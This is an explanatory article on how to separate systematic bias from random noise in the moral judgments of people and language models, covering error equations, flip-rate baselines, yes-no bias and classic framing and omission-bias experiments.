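# Systematic bias and random noise in the moral inconsistency of people and language models

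## What are bias and noise in moral judgment?

Moral inconsistency means judging cases differently when the judge would see no morally relevant difference between them. Psychologists have long studied it in people, and computer scientists now study it in language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models' answers to moral questions also change with how a user asks. Bias is the part of this inconsistency that runs in a predictable direction, and noise is the remaining scatter. People and models may differ in their proportions of bias and noise, which matters in practice because a remedy that removes noise can leave bias unchanged.

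Suppose six patients have a fatal infection and a doctor has a small stock of the only drug that treats it. If she gives full doses to two patients, those two will certainly live and the other four will die. If she divides the drug among all six, there is a one-in-three chance that they all live and a two-in-three chance that they all die. When an interviewer tells a man that "two will be saved" under the full-dose plan, he says the doctor should choose it. When the interviewer instead tells him that "four will die" under the same plan, he says she should divide the drug. Psychologists call this a framing effect, which is a change of judgment caused by a change in description that leaves the facts the same.

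On Thursday the interviewer reads out the "saved" version again, word for word, and this time the man picks the gamble. He may have slept badly, or there may be no reason anyone could find.

He has contradicted himself in two ways, once across wordings and once across days, but neither reversal alone shows whether bias or noise produced it. To tell, the interviewer needs more people or more cases. Suppose a hundred people hear both versions. If nearly everyone who switches moves towards the gamble when the word "die" appears, the wording shifts answers in a consistent direction, which is bias. If as many switch one way as the other, the group shows only scatter.

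### The error equation and the kinds of noise

The usual vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, illustrates the terms with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team is biased. Its shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, so anyone could bet on where the next shot will go and guess at a cause, such as a bent gunsight. Another team is noisy, with shots landing all around the bull's-eye, so its past shots hardly help predict the next one. A team can also be both biased and noisy.

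The arithmetic is short. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's two equations. The error in a single judgment is the bias (the average error) plus a leftover "noisy error", and over many judgments

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Take three courts that sentence the same offender to 6, 8 and 10 years, and suppose that the crime deserves exactly 5. The errors are 1, 3 and 5, so the mean squared error is (1 + 9 + 25) / 3, or about 11.7. The average error is 3, which contributes 9. The sentences lie 2 below, 0 and 2 above their own average, which contributes (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7. The two parts add up without remainder because the deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the cross-term between bias and noise drops out. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman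 called the equation "completely trivial" and also extremely important: everybody already agreed that bias was a big problem, and the equation puts noise on the same footing.

Noise has several sources. Level noise arises because judges differ in average severity. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of American asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Pattern noise arises because judges react differently to particular cases. Two head teachers may be equally strict over a year, but if one is hard on cheating and soft on fighting and the other is the reverse, which of them punishes a pupil more harshly depends on the offence. Occasion noise arises because the same judge varies from time to time. A head teacher may expel a pupil on Monday for cheating that would have earned only a warning on Friday.

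*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that the book treats occasion noise as the smaller part of pattern noise. It is better to separate the two when studying moral inconsistency, because only occasion noise makes a single judge decide the same case differently. Level and pattern noise are disagreements between judges, each of whom may be perfectly consistent over time.

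Whether a constant lean counts as bias or noise also depends on whether we look at one judge or several. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books uses the word "bias" for a judge who grants parole in 5% of cases while a colleague grants it in 95% of the same cases. Each judge does have a constant lean, but the difference between them is a textbook case of level noise, since they lean in opposite directions and a prisoner cannot know which of them he will get. Similarly, a lean that is fixed in one model becomes scatter in a study that pools twenty models.

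Noise can have causes. Hai-Jew quotes the book on this point, "Causally, noise is nowhere; statistically, it is everywhere." The book lists bad weather and bad moods among the sources of occasion noise. An experimenter who controlled mood might find that it pushes everyone's judgments in the same direction, but when mood isn't recorded, its effect looks like random scatter.

### Judging without a right answer

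In the sentencing example, we assumed that the crime deserved 5 years. Nobody can look up the correct answer to a real moral question, and this affects the bias and noise terms of the equation very differently.

Noise in moral judgment can be measured without knowing the correct answer, as long as a researcher has several judgments of the same case. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with a target seen from the back: the bull's-eye is hidden, but anyone can still see which teams scatter their shots. Bias, in their sense, is distance from the bull's-eye, so measuring it requires a correct answer. They concede this in a passage of their book that Hai-Jew quotes, writing that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since error presupposes a true value.

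Noise, too, is hard to define for moral judgments. The book defines it as *unwanted* variation, and the *Michigan Law Review* piece objects that this doesn't settle which variation is unwanted. If some judges are lenient and others average, the definition gives no reason to call the lenient ones noisy. The objection is strong when it concerns disagreement between people. If two thoughtful people differ about assisted suicide, it isn't obvious that either is mistaken, and few would want a procedure that removed the difference. The objection is much weaker when one person gives both answers in the same week and can't name anything that changed.

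Moral theory does not supply a bull's-eye that everyone accepts. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences alone, can describe much of everyday morality as a set of rules of thumb that misfire. Opponents can say the same of utilitarianism, and neither side will accept the other's theory as the standard. Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, argues that some moral errors can be identified without relying on any contentious moral view. The example of the six patients supports him, since hardly any theory makes their treatment depend on whether the interviewer says "saved" or "die". His claim is harder to apply to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, because people have long disputed whether that tendency is an error at all.

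Researchers can identify bias in moral judgment without a moral theory or a known correct verdict, by looking for shifts in a consistent direction. They change something that the judge agrees is irrelevant, then check whether the verdicts shift the same way across cases, judges or occasions. If they do, the shift counts as bias. One example is yes–no bias, a tendency to favour one answer word however the question is phrased. A judge who leans towards "no" will answer "no" to both "Is it wrong to read a partner's messages?" and "Is it acceptable to read a partner's messages?", and so will excuse and condemn the same act.

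Testing for consistency shows that at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be revised, but not which one. It also misses errors that a judge makes consistently, so a judge who condemned left-handedness in every wording on every day would get a perfect score. And it relies on the judge's own view of what is relevant, which is hard to establish for a language model. A researcher can ask the model whether the order of the options ought to matter, but wording can influence that reply as easily as the verdicts it is supposed to check. This hardly matters for spelling or the order of answers, since nobody would defend their relevance, but it matters a good deal for the difference between acts and omissions, which some people do consider relevant.

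A case-specific wording effect is a shift in judgment that recurs whenever a given case is reworded in a given way, but whose direction differs from case to case. For example, a certain rewording might always make a judge harsher about a broken promise and more lenient about a theft. The shift is arbitrary but repeatable, so it is not occasion noise. It is not a bias across cases either, because it has no common direction.

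Two measures help separate bias from noise. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the researcher alters the case or the question. Self-disagreement is the share of cases on which a judge gives different verdicts when the case and question stay the same. A flip rate means little without the self-disagreement rate, since some of the verdicts would have changed anyway.

### What a stranger needs to know about language models

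A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The program then draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats. If "acceptable" has a probability of 0.7 and "wrong" has 0.3, a user who asks ten times will see "wrong" about three times.

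Resampling means giving a model the identical prompt again and recording the new answer. In a fresh session the model has no access to its earlier answer, so researchers can collect repeated judgments unaffected by memory, which psychologists can rarely do with people. As Hai-Jew quotes from *Noise*, people who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier answer, to save effort and to stay consistent, which hides their occasion noise.

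A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each word. At temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring word, which should make the output fixed, though in practice a little variation remains. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to two small OpenAI models that were grading other models' answers. Between temperature 1 and temperature 0, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini (2024), but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini (2025). The test used just 29 questions, none of them moral, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

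The rest of the variation comes from how the server batches its calculations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out that commercial services still give differing answers at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026) reports the lab's demonstration, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large open model produced 80 different texts. When the lab replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation has a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. On a moral question, it should therefore show up mostly when the model's probabilities are split between answers.

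Switching off sampling can hide a model's inconsistency without removing it. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "acceptable" and 0.4 to "wrong", its repeated answers at temperature 1 will show how close the call is. At temperature 0 it will answer "acceptable" almost every time, which looks like a firm opinion. *GYROval* quotes Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may reduce variance only "by injecting bias into the estimator".

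Fine-tuning is further training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, and it can change which answers a model favours. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Users cannot set the temperature on many of these models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that a direct request to OpenAI's service that sets the temperature returns an error, and that the model samples at its internal default.

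### Two rival hypotheses

On one view, people's moral judgments are biased in ways psychology can explain, while models' judgments are arbitrary. It holds that people rely on mental short cuts, which lead them wrong in consistent directions, whereas a model has only text, and anything in the text may change its answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) lists audits in which changes as small as the order, wording or labels of the answers altered models' results on moral, cultural and political tests. If this view is right, human judgments should shift in the same direction across cases, while the direction of models' shifts should vary unpredictably.

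The opposite view, that models are biased and people are noisy, grows out of a claim about algorithms that is older than chat assistants. At a conference in April 2018, Kahneman said of algorithms, "You present them the same problem twice, and you get the same output," and added that people are not like that (quoted in Relihan, *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*). Sunstein (2022) likewise wrote in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise but can encode or perpetuate discrimination, for instance when their inputs already reflect it.

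Sunstein's favourite example is bail. His lecture *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, describes an algorithm that predicts which defendants will flee or reoffend, and calls it less biased than human judges and "not at all noisy". The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, largely because of a bias: they gave too much weight to the current charge when it was minor. Sunstein, who made the older claim, therefore thinks people are both biased and noisy. The hypothesis that people are noisy and models biased is a sharper version of his claim, and its best support must come from other work.

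Shaw and colleagues placed short, irrelevant stories, about a picnic or a foul smell, before moral dilemmas and measured how four models' answers changed. Unpleasant stories generally lowered the probability of the choice that followed a common moral rule, while pleasant ones tended to raise it, though less reliably. This directional effect resembles older findings on people, who were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. But in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, every kind of story lowered this probability, including pleasant ones, so part of the largest drop (over 30%) must come from the mere presence of extra text.

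Random errors in a text can bias a model's judgments in one direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos, slang spelling and broken punctuation to texts that four models were checking for social prejudice. In all twenty-five conditions, with results pooled across the models, these changes made the models label neutral texts as prejudiced more often than they made them miss actual prejudice.

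Kahneman's older claim that algorithms are noise-free does not apply to a model that samples its answers. He was talking about programs that always return the same output for the same input, whereas sampling is designed to vary the output. The *Michigan Law Review* piece had already questioned whether trained systems are noise-free, because they learn from noisy human decisions and may copy the noise. It allows that such a system could still be called noiseless if it consistently repeats what it has copied, in which case the noise has become bias.

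Language models also differ from the bail algorithm in their input, and setting the temperature to 0 does not remove this difference. The bail algorithm uses recorded facts such as prior history and the current offence, so two clerks who enter the same record get the same score. A language model takes prose as input, and the same case can be worded in many ways. Even a model that always gives the same answer to an identical prompt could therefore acquit a man in one paraphrase and condemn him in another.

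## How can bias and noise be told apart?

If a model acquits a man in one paraphrase of a story and condemns him in another, the reversal could come from a bias, a quirk of that story, or chance. To find out which, a researcher has to put several cases to several judges in several wordings, ask each question more than once, and estimate how much of the variation comes from the case, the judge, the wording and the occasion. Statisticians call this a variance decomposition. Psychologists use one version of it, generalizability theory, for tests scored by human raters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts it to language models.

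### The parts of a judgment

Suppose that judges rate how wrong various acts are, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as an act can be). Any one rating is the average of all ratings plus a string of adjustments:

judgment = average + case + judge + wording + case-by-wording + judge-by-wording + leftover scatter

| Adjustment | What it captures | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Some acts are worse than others | Neither bias nor noise, since judges ought to respond to it |
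| Judge | Some judges are harsher than others | Level noise |
| Wording | A wording moves every judge the same way on every case | Shared bias |
| Case-by-wording | A wording makes judges harsher on some cases and more lenient on others | Case-specific wording effect |
| Judge-by-wording | A wording makes some judges harsher and others more lenient | Bias of an individual judge |
| Leftover scatter | A rating changes although judge, case and wording stay the same | Mostly occasion noise |

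Suppose a strict judge reads about a theft in the present tense instead of the past. The average rating is 0.50. Theft is worse than the typical case (+0.15), and the judge is strict (+0.10). The present tense makes judges a little harsher on average (+0.05), especially about this theft (+0.04), but it affects this judge less than most (−0.02). These effects leave +0.03 unexplained, which brings the rating to 0.85.

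The researcher finds these adjustments by comparing averages. The wording adjustment, for instance, is the average of all present-tense ratings minus the average of all ratings. Whatever the averages can't account for goes into the leftover, so the leftover can include systematic effects that the formula omits. The formula above has no adjustment for pattern noise, which arises when judges react differently to particular cases, so this noise would end up in the leftover and be mistaken for chance. Messing's version has a separate term for pattern noise.

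### Shifts of equal size

For example, two judges could rate four dilemmas, first in the original wording and then in a new one. The table shows each judge's new rating minus the old.

| | Broken promise | Theft | Lie | Betrayal | Mean shift | Mean squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| Judge B | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

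A and B are equally inconsistent when measured by mean squared shift, which is 0.09 for both. This measure splits in the same way as the error equation, into the square of the mean shift plus the variance of the shifts around their mean. The squared mean shift accounts for all of A's 0.09, while the variance accounts for all of B's.

Anyone who knows about A's shift can remove it by subtracting 0.3 from every rating that A gives in the new wording. Doing the same to B would leave shifts of 0, −0.6, 0 and −0.6, and would double the mean squared shift to 0.18. For either judge, averaging the ratings of the two versions of each dilemma removes the inconsistency, because users get the same rating whichever version they choose, though that rating may still be wrong. Averaging repeated ratings of the same wording doesn't help with either judge, since a hundred more ratings in the new wording would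 only measure the same shifts more exactly.

A third judge, C, might produce exactly B's row of shifts by chance. Running the whole test again can tell B from C. B's shifts will again be +0.3, −0.3, +0.3, −0.3, while C's might be −0.3, −0.3, +0.3, +0.3. C has occasion noise, which averaging over repeats does reduce. A study that asks each question only once cannot tell these judges apart. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how far rewordings change models' scores on standard tests. It used one run per item and rewording, so it describes its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound that includes any run-to-run variation.

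Four dilemmas are also too few. If a judge's shifts were random, with either direction equally likely, they would all go the same way one time in eight, and the judge would then look just like A. Fixing this takes more dilemmas rather than more repeats of the same four.

Showing that a bias is shared also requires testing more than one judge. If another judge shifted by −0.3 on every dilemma, averaging that judge's shifts with judge A's would show no effect of wording, although each judge has a strong and perfectly regular bias.

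### Asking the same question both ways round

Yes–no bias calls for a slightly different calculation, because turning a question round reverses the meaning of the answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, pairs two questions about one course of action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when endorsing it means answering "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability that it endorses the action when that means answering "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

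z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

where z is the model's stance on the action and b is the pull of the question's form.

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve of the doctor's plan?" in 30% of runs (p₊ = 0.30), and "no" to "Do you oppose the doctor's plan?" in 90% (p₋ = 0.90). Then z = 0.20 and b = −0.60, so the model mildly favours the plan but has a strong tendency to answer "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model rejects the plan, while someone who asked only the second would conclude that it strongly supports the plan.

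The formulas are easier to see on a scale from −1 (never endorses) to +1 (always endorses), where the two probabilities become −0.40 and +0.80. The stance is their midpoint, 0.20. Each score lies 0.60 from the midpoint, and the bias is −0.60. It is negative because the question with "yes" as the endorsing answer got the lower score.

The model said "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and to the second 10% of the time. The difference of 0.20 is z, the stance, not yes–no bias. If a researcher reported it as bias, a model with firm views and no bias would get a large score.

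A single pair of questions still leaves b ambiguous, because "yes" is usually printed before "no" and the model may be reacting to an answer's position rather than the word itself. Huang therefore also reverses the printed order. For example, b might be −0.60 with "yes" printed first and −0.20 with "no" printed first. The average, −0.40, is the effect of the word, which stays the same when the order is reversed. Half the difference, −0.20, is the effect of position, which here favours whichever answer is printed last.

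Incidental phrasing also affects answers, so Huang used twelve matched pairs of questions for each dilemma. Huang found some effect of phrasing in every model configuration tested. The study made 1.35 million calls, but its margins of error depend on the number of dilemmas, which was at most eighteen per comparison.

### Why a flip rate needs a baseline

Many studies report only a flip rate, not signed shifts. The flip rate has to be compared with how often the judge disagrees with itself on the same question. A short calculation shows how large that baseline can be.

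Consider a judge who condemns an act in 90% of runs and acquits in the other 10%. Two runs disagree if the judge condemns and then acquits, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or acquits and then condemns, which has the same probability. Together that makes

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

with nothing altered. A researcher who reworded such a judge's cases and found a flip rate of 18% would have found no sign of an effect. For a judge who is evenly split the baseline rises to 50%, and for one who gives the same verdict 99% of the time it falls to about 2%.

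In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and altered them in several ways. As a baseline, they also measured how often the models' verdicts changed when the dilemmas were left unaltered, which was in 4–13% of cases. Surface edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, so most of those changes may be random noise. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above what the baseline could explain.

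The baseline has to compare the same number of answers as the flip rate does. Two runs of the 90% judge disagree 18% of the time, but three runs include at least one disagreement 27% of the time. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answer 15 survey questions in the role of 1,000 real Europeans, three times each with identical prompts. Any two answers differed 29.5% of the time, but in 42.1% of the sets of three, the answers were not all the same.

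High agreement can mislead in the opposite direction. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated answers to a question about interest in politics matched 92.1% of the time, the highest rate among the fifteen questions. But the model answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of the people it played, so answers for two different people would have matched at least 78% of the time. They also measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation between answers that persists when the question is repeated. Political interest had the lowest, at 0.645, against an average of 0.825.

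Even with a proper baseline, flip rates are poor at detecting small effects. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on testing medical AI systems for unfairness, explains why. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of condemnation from 0.9 to 0.8. A run with the old wording and a run with the new one will disagree 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). Two runs with the same wording will disagree 18% of the time if it is the old wording and 32% if it is the new, which gives an average baseline of 25%. The excess is only one percentage point, the square of the shift (0.1² = 0.01), even though the rewording changes one verdict in ten on balance.

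Many researchers would measure the baseline only in the original wording, which can overstate or understate the effect of rewording. In the example, this gives an excess of 26 − 18 = 8 points. If the rewording instead raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the flip rate is still 26% but the original baseline is 32%, so the judge seems *more* consistent across wordings than across repetitions of the original. A flip rate at or below this baseline is therefore not evidence that the wording has no effect.

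Comparing the probabilities themselves is better because it shows the shift of 0.1 at full size and with its sign. In simulations from *Compared to What?* (2026), flip rates lost almost all power to detect a change when nearly all the answers were the same, while measures that compared the model's full answer probabilities on each item kept theirs. The sign matters as much as the sensitivity, because judge A, who always gets harsher, and judge B, who sometimes gets harsher and sometimes more lenient, can have the same flip rate.

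### Noise that looks like bias

Errors in a consistent direction suggest bias, except near the ends of a rating scale, where random errors also tend to fall in one direction. For example, a judge who believes that an act deserves the maximum rating can err only by rating it too low.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, calculated the effect for judgments of probability. They suppose that a person estimates how likely an event is by going through remembered episodes and counting those that contain it, but misreads each episode with a small probability d. Misreading a "yes" is exactly as likely as misreading a "no". If the true proportion is P, the average estimate will be

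P + d − 2dP

With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.14 for an event whose true probability is 0.05, and 0.86 for one at 0.95. At 0.5 the errors balance and the average estimate is correct. The person appears biased against extreme answers, although the only fault is random misreading. Averaging repeated estimates doesn't remove the error, because the average for the first event settles on 0.14, not 0.05.

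Random noise in moral verdicts can look like bias when a study tests only one kind of case. Suppose a model condemns a serious wrong in 90% of runs, and typos in the text randomly reverse 10% of its verdicts. Its rate of condemnation falls to 82%, so a researcher who tested only serious wrongs would conclude that typos make the model more lenient. If the model condemns trivial offences in 10% of runs, the same typos raise that rate to 18%, and a researcher who tested only trivial offences would conclude that typos make it harsher. Testing both kinds of case helps tell noise from bias, because random reversals move both rates towards 50%, whereas a real bias towards leniency lowers both.

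The choice of cases can make random noise look like bias. Suppose a judge condemns at random 90% of the time, whatever the case. The judge hears a hundred cases, condemns 90, and then hears them all again unchanged. About nine of the 90 condemnations will become acquittals, and about nine of the ten acquittals will become condemnations, so the changes balance. But a researcher who reworded only the 90 condemned cases, to test whether kinder language makes the judge more lenient, would see about nine change to acquittals and none change the other way, even though the wording had no effect.

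A similar problem arose in a dispute about confidence. Some psychologists had found that people were underconfident in their probability estimates, and others that they were overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error could produce both findings. If an analyst selects events that are truly 95% likely, errors will pull the average estimate below 95%. If the analyst instead selects the occasions when people said 95%, many of those estimates will be too high because of random error, and the events will happen less than 95% of the time.

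*Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases* (Hilbert, 2012) extends the argument to eight known biases and derives each from noise in how people store and retrieve evidence. This shows that noise alone could produce them, though Hilbert is clear that other causes might too. He favours noise because it is the simpler explanation, which is a weak reason when the rival explanations have experimental support.

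Costello and Watts have a better argument, because their account makes a prediction that could fail. They asked people for four probabilities: that A happens, that B happens, that both happen, and that at least one does. In probability theory, the first two must have the same sum as the last two. If random misreading distorts all four estimates by the formula above, the distortions cancel and the sums should still match on average. In their two experiments the sums were very close, even though the separate estimates were off. There is no reason to expect a mental shortcut to produce errors that cancel this way. This test does not carry over to moral verdicts, because no comparable law connects them.

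A bias can also be hidden near the ends of a scale. Huang treats each answer as depending on how far the language model's stance is from a tie, plus or minus a constant shift set by the form of the question. The probability follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1, so the same shift changes it less there. With one plausible choice of settings, a shift that creates a gap of 0.46 between the paired questions at an exact tie creates a gap of only 0.04 on a dilemma where the language model is nearly certain. A set of easy dilemmas would therefore make almost any language model look unbiased.

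This also means that a uniform bias can shift judgments by very different amounts from case to case, and part of it will then appear in the decomposition as a case-by-wording effect. Shifts that differ only in size are therefore weak evidence that a model reacts arbitrarily to each case. Shifts in opposite directions, like judge B's, are much stronger evidence, because an S-shaped curve can shrink a shift but can't reverse it.

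### Is a resampled model one person or many?

To compare people with models, a researcher must decide whether a model's ten answers to the same question are like one person's answers on ten occasions or like the answers of ten people. In the first case, the variation among the answers corresponds to occasion noise. In the second, it corresponds to disagreement within a crowd, and the model's answers should vary much more than any single person's.

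A model learns from text by millions of people, so its probabilities might reflect how those people would split on a moral question. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) adopted this interpretation in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts on each, and queried each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts. If resampling a model were like polling a crowd, the model's verdicts should have split in similar proportions to the human ones.

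The models matched people's verdicts only where people largely agreed. Among ten models from 2025 or earlier, the best individual models differed from the human share of "acceptable" verdicts by 0.25 on average, and by about 0.34 on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly. On those dilemmas, the models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable". Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender did not help. Combining answers from different models reduced the average difference slightly, to 0.22.

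Suchecki and Florès gave each simulated respondent the country, circumstances and personal values of one real person. Real people who match on all of these still differ a great deal in their opinions, but the scatter among GPT-5-mini's repeated answers was only 12% of that remaining variation. Resampled answers therefore can't be treated as answers from different people.

That survey can't show whether a resampled model behaves like one person retested, because each person answered only once. The variation among people therefore combines lasting differences of opinion with changes each person might have made if asked again the next day. Separating the two requires questioning the same people twice. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) did this with reasoning problems, though not moral ones. Two sets of answers from the same person were more alike than sets from different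 people, but whether the sets came from the same person explained only a small part of how much they differed.

Occasion noise in people is the closest match for the variation from resampling a model, because in both cases the same judge answers the same question again. The match is loose, since mood and memory affect a person's second answer, whereas a model's answers vary mainly because of sampling. A different model is the closest equivalent to a different person, and differences in severity between models correspond to level noise between people.

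Experiments on wording raise a similar problem. Psychologists often show each participant only one of two wordings, so that nobody notices the difference. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other approve, the wording has shifted approval by 30 points, but the flip rate is unknown because each person answered only once. It must be at least 30%, and it could be far higher if many people would have switched in each direction. A model's flip rate is easy to measure because researchers can give it both versions in separate sessions, where the first answer can't affect the second. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 30-point difference between groups, which measures only the net shift.

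### Noise depends on what varies

A model's sensitivity to wording can produce either bias or noise. If a benefits office puts every appeal to a model in one fixed template, and the template makes the model harsher, the effect is a bias because it disadvantages every applicant equally. If applicants write in their own words, the same sensitivity produces noise, because some happen to choose phrasing that makes the model harsher and others choose phrasing that makes it more lenient.

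Statisticians call a factor fixed when the study is about the particular versions it includes, and random when those versions stand in for many others. Messing treats wordings as random, since the researcher could have written different ones, and models as fixed, since people usually choose a model on purpose. Averaging over ten wordings then divides the variance from wording by ten, while repeating one wording ten times doesn't reduce it.

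In one of Messing's examples, three language models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. Differences in overall severity between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular replies made up another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but the judge-by-wording term contributed 12.4%. Changes in wording shifted individual judges in different directions, and these shifts largely cancelled when the three were averaged. They would not cancel for a user who relied on only one of these judges.

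Messing also estimated that using three wordings and three judges, with no repeats, would cut the expected error of the average score by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Using five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

Other papers divide the same variation differently. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability estimates obey the laws of probability, using three wordings of each question. It counts disagreement between the wordings as noise, and calls a model incoherent only if its estimates break those laws under all three. Averaging three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance, so the paper subtracts that third before judging the model. Judge B's shifts recur exactly each time the test is repeated, but they would count as noise if the wordings varied in this way.

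*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the scatter from repetition and from wording separately, first over ten repeats of one prompt and then, with the temperature at 0, over thirty versions of the prompt. It treats differences between models as the signal, whereas Messing counts differences between judges as error. Both choices suit their purpose, since the paper compares models and Messing wants a verdict that doesn't depend on the choice of judge. "Variance" also has more than one meaning. In machine learning it traditionally meant differences between retrained copies of a model, but *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses it for differences between the answers of a single model.

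The choice also determines whether a result describes a model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares two sources of variation in models' apparent preferences: differences between models that hold across questionnaires, and differences that change with the questionnaire. It divides the second by the sum of the two. If the ratio is near one, a claim that a model cares more about fairness than about loyalty applies only to that model with that questionnaire, and another questionnaire could reverse it.

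## How much of human moral inconsistency is shared bias?

Most psychologists who study moral inconsistency have looked for shared bias, usually by changing the wording of a case or the order of cases. Several of these changes shift people's verdicts in a consistent direction. The best-known change reverses the majority verdict, but typical shifts are much smaller. The experiments rarely show how many individuals change their verdicts, and philosophers disagree about whether some of the shifts are mistakes.

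### "Saved" and "die"

The choice between saving two patients for certain and gambling on all six is a small version of a problem that Amos Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. In their version, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between a safe programme, under which 200 people "will be saved", and a gamble with the same one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group had the same choice, but read that 400 people "will die" under the safe programme. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% of the first group chose the safe programme, but only 22% of the second did.

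The usual explanation is that people see outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and avoid risk when they stand to gain but accept it when they stand to lose. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone is dead, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everyone is alive, so each death is a loss. This explanation doesn't depend on the disease, so the same shift should appear in other stories with the same structure.

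Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested the framing effect on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, who might be expected to resist it, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read the disease story and one about a nuclear accident. In the first story they read, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned people saved, and 79% did when the options mentioned deaths. The figures for the other group were 43% and 83%.

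Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long to answer, but the wording affected them as much as it affected the other participants. Most of the philosophers (62%) had already heard of framing effects, but the wording still affected them.

Wording also matters in the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that more people agreed to divert the trolley when the question was worded in terms of saving the five than in terms of killing the one. They cautioned that their wording and order effects were not always large and did not always appear.

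### Harm done and harm allowed

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) studied omission bias with a story about John, a club tennis player due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains a pepper Ivan is allergic to. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John keeps quiet. Either way, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins. The 57 students read the endings side by side and rated how immoral John was in each. They often rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, confirmed the result and also found it when different people read each ending.

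Spranca and colleagues considered several explanations. People may react more strongly to the results of actions because they can easily imagine not having acted. That would make good deeds look better as well as bad deeds worse. Or people may treat the result of doing nothing as their starting point, so that harm from acting counts as a loss and harm from inaction only as a missed gain. Inaction should then look better whether the outcome is good or bad. People may also think that a person who does nothing causes nothing. Finally, they may be applying a sensible rule of thumb too broadly, since harmful acts usually involve more malice and effort than harmful omissions.

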